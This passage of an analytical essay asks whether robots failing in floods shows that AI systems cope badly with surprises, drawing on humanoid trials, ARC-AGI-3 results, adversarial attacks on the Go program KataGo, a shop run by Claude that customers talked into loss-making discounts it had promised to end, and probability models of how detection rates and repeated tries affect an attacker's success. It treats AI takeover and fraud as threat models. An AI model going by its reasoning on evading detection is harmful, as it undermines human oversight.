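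The company's robot succeeded in 52% of its attempts and was mostly four to ten times slower than a person. Progress is still remarkably fast, especially since Holson, who set the tasks, had tried to choose ones just beyond what robots could do. In January 2026 he released a harder list, with tasks like making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announcement that anyone had solved any of them.

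Figure has done better on endurance. In May 2026 it livestreamed its humanoids sorting parcels at its headquarters in San Jose. The planned eight-hour shift lasted 200 hours, and the robots sorted nearly 250,000 parcels without a hardware failure, according to Human Progress' *Humanoid robots process 250k packages without failure*. That is about one parcel every three seconds. The robots worked in turns, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, so no single machine ran for 200 hours. TechRepublic cautions in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* that the evidence comes from Figure's own broadcast.

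AgiBot claims even higher reliability in a working factory. Four of its robots checked tablet computers during an eight-hour shift in the Chinese city of Nanchang, handling 310 an hour with a success rate above 99.9%, according to 24 Chasa's *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника*. AgiBot reported that in a later six-day trial there, its robots performed more than 60,000 tasks with a 99.99% success rate, which would mean about six failures. The company broadcast that trial live too, according to Lebanon 24's *روبوتات صينية تنفّذ عشرات آلاف المهام داخل مصنع*.

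The setting explains the difference between these figures and success rates of 54% or 27%. The tablets arrived on a production line, and the robots could adjust if one was up to a centimetre out of place, which is a variation an engineer can prepare for. In Guru and colleagues' rooms, the target could be anywhere, including under other objects.

AgiBot held its next trial in a more ordinary setting, a Shanghai convenience store, where six of its robots worked for 24 hours from 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026. They completed 1,730 tasks, including making 147 coffees and fetching 369 products, according to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store*. Antena 3's *6 roboți au fost puși să lucreze non-stop, 24 de ore* (2026) reports that staff deliberately made some of the work hard by asking for sugar-free Coca-Cola instead of the normal kind, moving chewing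 gum to the wrong shelves, and blocking an aisle with a person and a box.

Four of the six robots met AgiBot's own performance standard. The one that restocked the shelves couldn't keep up with sales. The cleaning robot found a full rubbish bin in its path, strayed from its route, left the shop and didn't return. The six robots averaged one task each every five minutes, and nearly 40% of the tasks were greeting or talking to customers. Even so, a robot that can make coffee for real customers for a whole day is far more capable than the 2015 robots that couldn't get out of a car.

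Robots are also getting much cheaper. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, another Chinese manufacturer, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400 yuan, according to the Hindustan Times. Righetti's lab paid around $1 million for a humanoid in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent now costs about $50,000. Lower prices can also help robots become more skilled, because a company with more robots at work can collect more data from them.

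### Doing it once and doing it for years

A video of a robot doing a task shows that it has succeeded at least once, but a useful robot may have to repeat the task hundreds of times a day for years. At 300 repetitions a day, a success rate of 99% means three failures every day, and 99.99% means about one a month. Whether one failure a month is acceptable depends on how much harm it could do, which is greater for a dropped pan of hot oil than for a dropped parcel.

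Figure's 200-hour trial, the longest of these, lasted just over eight days, so it reveals little about what breaks in the second year of use. A robot may also need new training when its task changes. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a Galbot robot take medicine boxes off shelves in a Chinese warehouse. It took about 40 seconds per item, although Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. The company had to train the robot separately on every product the warehouse added.

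All of these tests and trials took place indoors. Outdoors, rain, mud and dust get into joints and onto cameras, the ground is uneven, and no engineer has arranged the objects. The start-up Dimensional recently advertised for people to walk its robot dogs around San Francisco to help the machines get better at navigating. Its founder, Stash Pomichter, told Asianet Newsable that AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, "are still very bad at controlling hardware". There is little public evidence of any general-purpose robot doing varied manual work outdoors for months without close human help.

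### What roboticists expect

The most optimistic forecasts come from people who build robots. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, thinks that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. He thinks AI can already string simple actions together into complex tasks, so robots only need to become reliable at the simple actions. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said at a Shanghai trade fair that the turning point may come far sooner than people had expected. He told City News Service that his biggest mistake of the past decade was "not believing in AI enough" (*Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*, 2026).

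Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but now says at least six. Understanding AI expects solving all the remaining problems to take many years, perhaps decades. Brooks is even more sceptical of the current approach because he thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind of data.

Manufacturers have an obvious interest in optimism, but there are also real disagreements, including over whether planning and movement can stay separate. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, wants robot companies to concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes and expects general AI companies to solve long-term planning. Understanding AI questions whether the work can be divided this way, because people often change their plans when they learn something halfway through a job. The results from Sharrock and colleagues support that doubt, at least for the models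 of 2025, since the planners did badly even when movement was easy.

People also disagree about whether more data alone will produce general skill. If Holson's tenfold rule holds, recording enough demonstrations in a lab soon becomes impractical. A large fleet of robots could make it practical to collect that much data. One robotics executive estimates that 10,000 robots would gather training data faster than YouTube accumulates video, and people could take over by remote control whenever the robots got stuck. But customers would first have to buy robots that are still unreliable.

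Sales of humanoid robots are growing quickly from a small base. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to the research firm IDC. Another firm, Counterpoint, found that over 60% of shipments in that period were for entertainment, data collection or research. If both are right, at most about 10,000 were for other uses. The bank Barclays expects 11 million humanoids to be working in China by 2035.

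The forecasters are also predicting different milestones. Gajewski's forecast is about what a robot will be capable of, while Holson's is about a product that someone can buy and rely on. Holson illustrates the gap with Waymo, which had cars driving on public roads in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024. In 2026, its cars were still getting stuck in floods.

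## Whether failing in the rain shows a general failure to cope with surprise

A careful sceptic can argue that a robotaxi stranded by a flood may have a weakness that goes beyond rain: the software learned from examples that didn't prepare it for this flood, and it couldn't work out what to do instead. If so, a system that tried to defraud a bank should fail in the same way, because the bank's staff will also do things that were not in its examples. The staff may be harder to deal with than a flood, since they would be trying to stop the system.

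This version includes the premise that was unstated in the argument from rain. That premise is a claim about how these systems work, so researchers can test it with evidence from outside robotics.

### Why the world is not like chess

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a related argument in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in late 2023. He thinks chess programs gave people, including Bostrom, the wrong idea about what more computing power can do. As a student in 2001, Lee helped write a chess program that beat his professor. It listed every possible sequence of four moves, scored the resulting positions by counting pieces, and worked backwards to the best first move, assuming each side would choose its best move. Modern programs can look dozens of moves ahead because both players see the whole board and the rules fix what every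 move does.

Lee argues that most important work is different because it depends on knowledge that a program can't calculate. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads and in private databases, an idea he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 case against central planning. It also transfers poorly between fields, since knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. Some of it can only be found by experiment, as when Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in his search for a good light-bulb filament. An AI trying to build a new weapon would need years of such trials, and the people helping it would want to know what they were working on. Lee therefore expects many AIs with different strengths, none of them able to take over the world.

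When Lee put this to him, Bostrom answered that a cleverer designer might choose a design that needs little testing, much as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. A reader commenting on the article pointed to AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft better than almost all humans, even though players can't see everything their opponents have. AlphaStar's success shows that hidden information alone doesn't prevent a machine from playing well. But a program can practise StarCraft as many times as needed, so the example doesn't address Lee's point about slow, expensive trials.

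Lee's argument is also too narrow for the sceptic's purpose. He explains why a machine would have to learn by trial and error, but doesn't show that it would learn badly that way. He accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. His argument is much weaker where trials are quick and easy, as in testing a piece of code. It also covers only taking over the world, not lesser harms.

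He did think the language models of 2023 were poor learners. He compared them to a student with very low fluid intelligence (the general capacity to learn new things and solve novel problems) who has to read thousands of documents on a topic before starting to understand it. That weakness would matter for fraud as well as for driving.

### Two explanations of the same failures

Sceptics argue that learned systems fail in floods, against strange opponents and on new kinds of puzzle for the same reason, because they cope only with situations that resemble their training.

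The competing explanation is that most physical failures come from problems specific to physical work, such as judging the depth of muddy water or grasping objects with robot hands that have little sense of touch. Neither problem would hamper a program that works only with text or code.

The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | If there is a common cause | If the causes are separate |
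|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar puzzles that need no sensors or hands | Systems fail at these too | Systems can do well while robots still struggle |
| Better robot controls, with the same AI model | Little improvement | Large improvement |
| The kind of mistakes that robots make | Misreading unusual situations | Fumbling, imprecise or late movements |

Both could be partly right. But Waymo's driving software and a chatbot are different programs, so a flooded car is evidence about a chatbot only if the weakness is common to learned systems in general.

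### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of the first prediction. It is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that measures how efficiently AI learns new skills. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the design. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell, but nobody explains what these do or how to win. The player has to experiment to work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan a way to reach it. Nothing changes between turns, so the player can think slowly without penalty. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had finished.

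The score rewards learning quickly. If a person needs *h* actions to complete a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 therefore gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level makes up only a fifteenth of the score.

The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model could get that score by finishing only the easy first level of each game, using nearly four times as many actions as a person. The games involved no rain or clumsy hand, so the result looked like strong support for a common cause. The foundation also had evidence that the model could see the grid and use the controls well enough. In a version of one game, Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1% when outside researchers ran it with software containing strategies they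 had worked out themselves. In another game, it still scored zero with the same software. The model could apply a strategy that people had given it, but apparently couldn't devise its own.

Part of the failure came from the test. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game and carries out its moves. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company had an interest in a better result, but a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play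 badly.

Then, in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the private games with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations.

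Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% are from different tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. News reports, including The Next Web's, had compared the 99.9% directly with Sol's 7.8%, and so credited the model with a gain that came partly from the harness. For comparing models, the right figure is Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, who could also remember what they had been thinking. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, though, while the human testers cost about $13.

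Astra's method is as informative as its score, because it resembles how a competent person deals with surprises. In one maze game, ARC Prize gave Astra a further harness that let it write and run code. Astra wrote a program to find its way around, added rules for fighting guards, then modelled the moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Waymo's cars were still getting stuck in floods two months later, so by the first test the causes look largely separate.

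There are two reasons for caution. First, a developer can train a model on many similar puzzles, which makes new ones less surprising. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours although nobody had mentioned it. Keeping the new games private reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Second, ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. In Lee's terms they are still rather like chess, except that the player starts without the rulebook. They don't test what happens when a human opponent studies the player and changes tactics.

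### Opponents who look for a weak spot

Go programs have faced opponents of that sort. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though it played ordinary Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. Its most effective method was to get KataGo to make a large ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo didn't treat the ring as in danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

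In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to fix the weakness: training KataGo on examples of the trick, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

These results are the best evidence for a common cause. Both players in Go can see the whole board, the game needs no sensors, and KataGo had trained on an enormous number of games. It still failed in a situation that it had rarely encountered, and fixing the known examples didn't teach it the general principle.

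However, the attackers had a big advantage because they could practise as much as they liked against an unchanging copy of KataGo. A bank doesn't get to practise thousands of times against the system that is about to defraud it. Unlike Astra in the maze, KataGo also can't take notes and reconsider its approach between games, so Pelrine could repeat the same trick.

Ordinary customers have outwitted a language model without any such preparation. In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic staff. They talked it into giving discounts and stocking metal cubes, which it sold at a loss. When someone questioned the discounts, it announced that it would end them, but it was offering them again within days.

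That model is much weaker than those of late 2026, and in a second phase with newer models and better tools the shop mostly stopped losing money. The first month is therefore poor evidence of what current systems can do. But the model had the prices and could interpret the messages, and it still could not consistently resist people who kept trying new requests over the month. That failure had nothing to do with perception or actuation.

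### A language model with a robot arm

If robots fail mainly because of their bodies and controls, an adaptable model should be able to operate a robot with suitable controls. The Economist reported (in an article republished by the Hindustan Times) that Astra can do this, although OpenAI didn't design it for the physical world. It could supposedly teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm.

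The claim appears to come from a demonstration described in Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra a cheap arm, some brushes and a picture of the bridge to copy. The painting was very good after five iterations. This was a single demonstration by an employee of the company that sells the model, and painting is a forgiving task because a slightly misplaced brushstroke need not ruin the picture.

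Other tests suggest that the improvement is real. In July 2026, two months before Astra's release, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose models could move a simulated arm directly. The best one completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. A specialised model had scored 86% on the same family of tasks, according to Understanding Robots. When Astra came out, the independent evaluator Robocurve found that it succeeded at putting a block in a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time in a simulated test by Nvidia, without extra training on robot data. The best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%, though in a separate run.

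The same model made a large advance both in unfamiliar games and in controlling robots. That is some evidence for a common cause, since a poor general ability to work out new situations may have been holding back both. OpenAI seems to be acting on this idea, because it has dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group.

The mistakes that remain are mostly physical. On RoboDojo, a simulated robot test, Astra did very well at tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled with tasks that needed precision, such as putting tubes in a rack, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that it had trouble coordinating a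 robot hand's fingers.

Astra was also extremely slow. Thirty seconds of simulated walking took 250 requests to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. The simulation paused while Astra computed each move, whereas conditions on a real flooded street would keep changing. When three researchers let Astra steer a real Toyota around traffic cones in a car park, it averaged less than one mile an hour, and a person kept a foot ready over the brake.

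Better controls improved performance without any change of model, as the separate-cause explanation predicts. In an experiment described in Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Robocurve let Astra adjust the speed of two robot arms and send several commands at once. Astra then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five out of ten, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the difference is large.

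The same article covers a November 2026 test of nine models on a simulated humanoid robot. All nine got full marks for finding their way through a warehouse, but none put any laundry in a washing machine. Every time a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had carried the box pressed between its palms, because grasping was so unreliable.

Some mistakes had little to do with dexterity or speed. The other three models in the car park mostly failed at the first bend because they couldn't work out which side of a diagonal row of cones to drive on, according to Srugim's *נתנו למודלי AI שונים לנהוג ברכב אמיתי*. Berman and colleagues asked models to steer a four-legged robot to a visible target when invisible walls blocked the direct path. Separate software handled the walking, so the model only had to notice that the robot wasn't getting through and try another way. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15%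 and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 3%. The sceptic has this kind of failure in mind, although both models are older than Astra.

### How much a stranded car should change one's mind

A failure is informative only if systems that adapt well are much less likely to fail in that way than systems that adapt badly. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that a driver copes well with surprises in general. If drivers who cope well would get stuck in a particular flood 5% of the time, and drivers who cope badly 50% of the time, learning that this driver got stuck should lower our estimate to about 9%, since 5 / (5 + 50) ≈ 0.09. So when a person fails in the rain, it is quite reasonable to infer that they cope badly with surprises in general.

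For a robot, the numbers might be 90% and 99%, because even a system that adapts very well will usually fail if it can't measure depth, feel what it is holding or react in time. The estimate then falls only from 50% to about 48%. All these figures are invented, but Astra's results suggest that the second case is closer to the truth for current machines. Being good at adapting seems to help a robot a great deal, but it wasn't enough for Astra, which learned unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people but couldn't coordinate a set of fingers.

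The size of the reduction should also depend on what went wrong. If a car stops because it can't tell how deep the water is, that is almost no evidence about its ability to adapt. The Atlanta car that took the deeper lane despite the example of other drivers justifies a larger reduction, but mainly in one's estimate of Waymo's driving software. When judging a language model, a wrong turn around the cones or a failure to get past an invisible wall is more relevant than anything a robotaxi does.

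Direct tests of a system's other abilities should count for far more than either. These tests currently support high estimates of how well systems solve new problems with fixed rules, and much less certain estimates of how well they do long jobs among people who are trying to trick them. For a sceptic who thinks that AI would fail against human opponents, the Go attacks and the loss-making shop are better evidence than the rain.

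## Why unreliability prevents some harms and not others

Even if the sceptic is right that a machine would fail at most things it attempted, how much protection this gives depends on how many failures the task allows. A man who can open only one lock in a hundred would be useless as a locksmith, because each customer needs him to open a particular door. He could still succeed as a burglar on a long street if nobody stopped him from trying every house.

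### Upkeep and damage

Upkeep, the work of keeping something going, is usually like a robot's long chores in that every step must go right. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 0.99, the chance of success is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. A hospital ventilator, for example, has to work every hour of the day, because failing for one hour can kill the patient even if it works for the other 23.

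One success is often enough to cause damage. If someone makes *N* independent tries and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the burglar tries 300 doors with *p* = 0.01, both hypothetical figures, his chance of at least one success is about 95%.

The same calculation works against the residents, who stay safe only if all 300 doors hold. If each door has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that they all do is about 5%. Protecting the street is upkeep, so the residents are the ones who need to be reliable.

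Many harms need only one successful try, but each try may take many steps. As an invented example, suppose a break-in takes 44 steps and the intruder gets each one right 90% of the time. A single try then succeeds about 1% of the time, and 300 tries give about a 95% chance of at least one success. If the break-in takes 100 steps, a single try succeeds only 0.003% of the time, and the intruder would need about 113,000 tries to reach 95%. Unreliability therefore protects poorly against short plans, but well against long ones unless someone can easily make 113,000 tries.

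### Second tries

A system that can repeat a failed step is much more likely to complete a long task. For example, if a step succeeds 90% of the time and the system gets three tries, the probability that all three fail is 0.1³, so *p* rises from 0.9 to 0.999. The chance of completing a task of 100 such steps then rises from 0.003% to 90%, even though the system is no better at any single try.

Physical mistakes often rule out a second try because they change the situation. The Waymo car that floated into Salado Creek couldn't back up and choose another road. Physical attempts also take time and wear out parts. Retrying is possible only when a failure leaves things more or less as they were, as when a simulated robot kept missing a spoon until it picked it up.

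An operator can often give software more than one attempt at a risky step. A program can save its state before the step and return to it if the step fails, or a hundred copies can each attempt the step from the same starting point. But some steps in software are final. Nobody can unsend a message that someone has read, and many accounts lock after a few wrong passwords.

Trying again also requires noticing the mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that avoided this requirement by voting on each move. Its task was a 20-disk puzzle that takes over a million moves, where a single wrong move would have spoiled the result. At an illustrative error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of finishing without an error, *p*ⁿ, would be practically zero. The system asked language models for each move several times, took a vote, and finished without an error.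 Most moves needed only the first few votes.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well because it divides into small moves that the system can vote on one at a time. Someone planning a fraud or running a power station would first have to work out the steps, several of which might depend on how other people react.

### How AI agents fail on long tasks

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that real AI agents roughly follow *p*ⁿ. He used results from METR, a non-profit that gives agents software tasks and records how long each task takes a person. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time.

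Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. If *h* is an agent's 50% horizon, it completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*), so *h* is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

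On this account, an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about 0.25, which is close to the prediction given how noisy the estimates are. The 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or less than a minute for that model.

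Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents have to get every part of a task right and are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to recover better. They had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, and still managed over 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would leave about 0.4%. (The paper gives 6.25% for this last figure, but it gets there by halving the chance at each doubling of length, when the model requires squaring it.)

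Two experiments measured task length in steps instead of the time a human would need. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine language models artificial tasks of up to 32 steps, such as following a hidden chain of links one at a time. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, *p*ⁿ fit the decline in success better than a straight line or a sudden drop did. Qwen2.5-72B followed every chain of two or four links but only 13% of chains with 16.

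Yet *p* changed during the longer runs, with average accuracy per step falling from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar decline when models had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. To find out why, they inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models were no less affected.

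Both experiments used models that are now old, and the weakness may not last. Sinha and colleagues found that models trained to write out their reasoning before answering were not thrown off by their earlier mistakes. One of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Small improvements in accuracy can also greatly increase the number of steps a system can complete. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which gives 69 steps at an illustrative *p* of 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. If people are protected only because a machine can't get through 100 steps, one tenfold cut in its error rate could remove that protection.

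### The 2026 argument over the half-life

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success is exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*). Here *s* sets the general level of reliability, and *k* describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is lower and rises if *k* is higher. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, so both seemed less likely to fail the further they got into a task.

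A falling failure rate makes agents better at very long tasks than the half-life would suggest, but worse at short ones. It also makes their highest levels of reliability hard to estimate. Ord noted that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the new curve, yet gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that this kind of data can't show that the failure rate declines within a task. In an invented example, half of all tasks are hard, and an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each hour of them. The other half are easy, and its chance is 90% per hour. The agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally difficult, a constant failure rate would give 49% for the two-hour tasks. The second hour therefore looks safer than the first, even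 though the failure rate never changes during any task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Running the same task twice can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. In the example, the agent succeeds on both runs of a one-hour task 53% of the time, which matches its success rate on two-hour tasks because two separate hours carry the same risk of failure as two hours in a row. If it succeeded on fewer than 53% of two-hour tasks, its failure rate would be rising as it worked, and if it succeeded on more, the rate would be falling.

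Zhao applied a more general version of this test to METR's repeated runs and found no clear decline for any model. In the older of METR's two data sets, results for the five strongest models all pointed to a rise. Results from the newer set were mixed, and the rise disappeared when the analysis included only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

The paper has a single author, who credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics, so others need to check it. Its test also depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, including that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones. An apparent rise might only mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) shows that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for an AI than going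 from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The half-life is still a reasonable rule of thumb for tasks near an agent's 50% horizon, but it is unsuitable for calculating how often an agent would fail at a job that needs 99.9% reliability, such as running a water supply.

### Getting caught

The burglar's 95% assumed that he could try every door. In reality, someone may see him rattling a handle and call the police. Let *d* be the probability that a failed try ends the whole campaign. Each try then has three possible results:

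- It succeeds, with probability *p*.
- It fails and ends the campaign, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*.
- It fails without consequences, and he moves on to the next door.

The third result only postpones the outcome. If he can keep trying indefinitely, the probability that he succeeds before he is caught is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). With *p* still at the invented 0.01, this is 91% if *d* is 0.001 and 5% if *d* is 0.2. He is as likely to succeed as to be caught when *d* is about the same as *p*.

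Better locks would also help more where failures are more likely to be caught. If new locks halved his success rate at each door to 0.005, his chance of getting in before being caught would fall from 5% to about 2.5% on the street where neighbours catch one failure in five. On the street where they catch one in a thousand, it would fall only from 91% to 83%, because he could try more doors.

People usually notice when a robot fails, for example by falling over outside a door. A failed attempt by software may look like a mistyped password or a wrong number. Anyone relying on a system's incompetence to prevent harm therefore needs to know how many of its failures someone would notice, and whether that person could stop the next attempt.

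### Failures that come together

All these formulas assume that each try is independent of the others. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, call that assumption "certainly wrong" for METR's data. When an AI ran the same task several times, it tended to succeed every time or fail every time. Zhao reports that they found this in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that has failed a task once will probably fail it again, so 300 tries at one obstacle may give it no better chance of success than a few independent tries would.

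A common-mode failure, like the one that stalled Waymo's cars during the power cut, is the extreme case. If all 300 doors on the street had the same lock, and there were a 1% chance that the burglar knew how to open it, his chance of getting into at least one house would drop from 95% to 1%. But if he did know how, he could get into every house. The average number of burgled houses would still be three, but either all 300 would be burgled or none would.

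The table compares the two extremes, using invented rates throughout.

| Illustrative case | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps succeed, at 99% each | 37% | 99% |
| At least one of 300 tries succeeds, at 1% each | 95% | 1% |
| Two backups both fail, at 1% each | 0.01% | 1% |

As the first row shows, a long task whose steps all succeed or fail together is as likely to succeed as a single step. For a given *p*, shared causes therefore help with upkeep and hinder an attacker who needs just one success. They also make backups less useful, as the last row shows. A backup is useful only if it can work when the main system doesn't, and another Waymo with the same software may not be able to help a stranded one.

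Retrying also doesn't help when failures share a cause. If a system fails a step because it lacks the right method, three tries are no more likely to succeed than one, and the chance of completing the 100-step task stays at 0.003%. Voting among models has the same weakness, because if they all make the same mistake, the wrong answer wins.

An attacker can make his attempts more independent by changing targets. Suppose one lock in ten is a cheap type that the burglar opens on 10% of his tries, and he can't open the others at all. His average success rate is still 1%. If he makes 300 tries at one randomly chosen door, he has about a 10% chance of getting in, because the lock is probably not the cheap type. Trying 300 different doors once each raises his chance to about 95%.

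### Staying within limits

The difference between upkeep and damage also follows from a more general result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) defines survival as keeping certain essential variables within limits. A mouse that escapes from a cat may have lost an ear, but its blood volume and temperature have stayed within the range it needs to live. An organism may be protected passively, as a tortoise is by its shell, or actively, as a fencer is by parrying.

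Active defence needs enough different responses. Ashby described it as a game played on a table. The disturbance determines the row, the defender then chooses the column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. He assumed that no column contains the same outcome twice, so a single response can't produce the same outcome against two different disturbances. With nine disturbances and three responses, the defender can't reduce the number of different outcomes below three. To get the same outcome every time, it needs nine responses.

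Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Let *V*_D, *V*_R and *V*_O be the logarithms of the numbers of possible disturbances, responses and outcomes. Then *V*_O is at least *V*_D − *V*_R. His example was a press photographer, who needs at least 20 camera settings to take equally good pictures of 20 subjects that differ in brightness and distance.

The law is about defence, but it also helps explain how an attacker can succeed without understanding the system or being able to respond to any disturbance. Suppose there are 1,000 possible disturbances and the defender has 990 responses (invented numbers again). At least ten disturbances then have no response. An attacker who picks disturbances at random has at least a 1% chance per try of hitting one of them, and so at least a 95% chance over 300 tries.

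Causing damage can require energy and access as well as variety. Ashby says explicitly that cybernetics takes energy for granted, but breaching a dam takes a lot of explosive, however many weak points the dam has, and somebody has to put the explosive in place. Ashby's law explains why damage can take less skill than upkeep, but it does not imply that a clumsy machine can always cause it.

### What a society can absorb

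A stronger objection is that one success rarely poses a serious threat to society. A burglary harms the owners of the house, but the town carries on. Shops hold stock, hospitals have generators, and repair crews restore power lines after every storm without having predicted which trees would fall.

Ashby also recognized that the surroundings sometimes block a disturbance before the defender does anything. If each response gives the same outcome against *b* different disturbances, the minimum for *V*_O falls to *V*_D − log *b* − *V*_R. If *b* were 100, for example, as few as ten responses could be enough for 1,000 disturbances. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the cybernetics website Principia Cybernetica, goes further and disputes the idea that only variety can destroy variety. Its example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and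 avoids poisons in quite a complex environment.

The model can account for resilience by requiring several successes at once. Suppose the town copes easily with up to nine burgled houses but gets into trouble at ten. With 300 independent tries, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of ten or more successes is about 0.1%, far below the 95% chance of at least one. This strongly supports the sceptic's case and explains why steady small accidents and crimes don't bring societies down.

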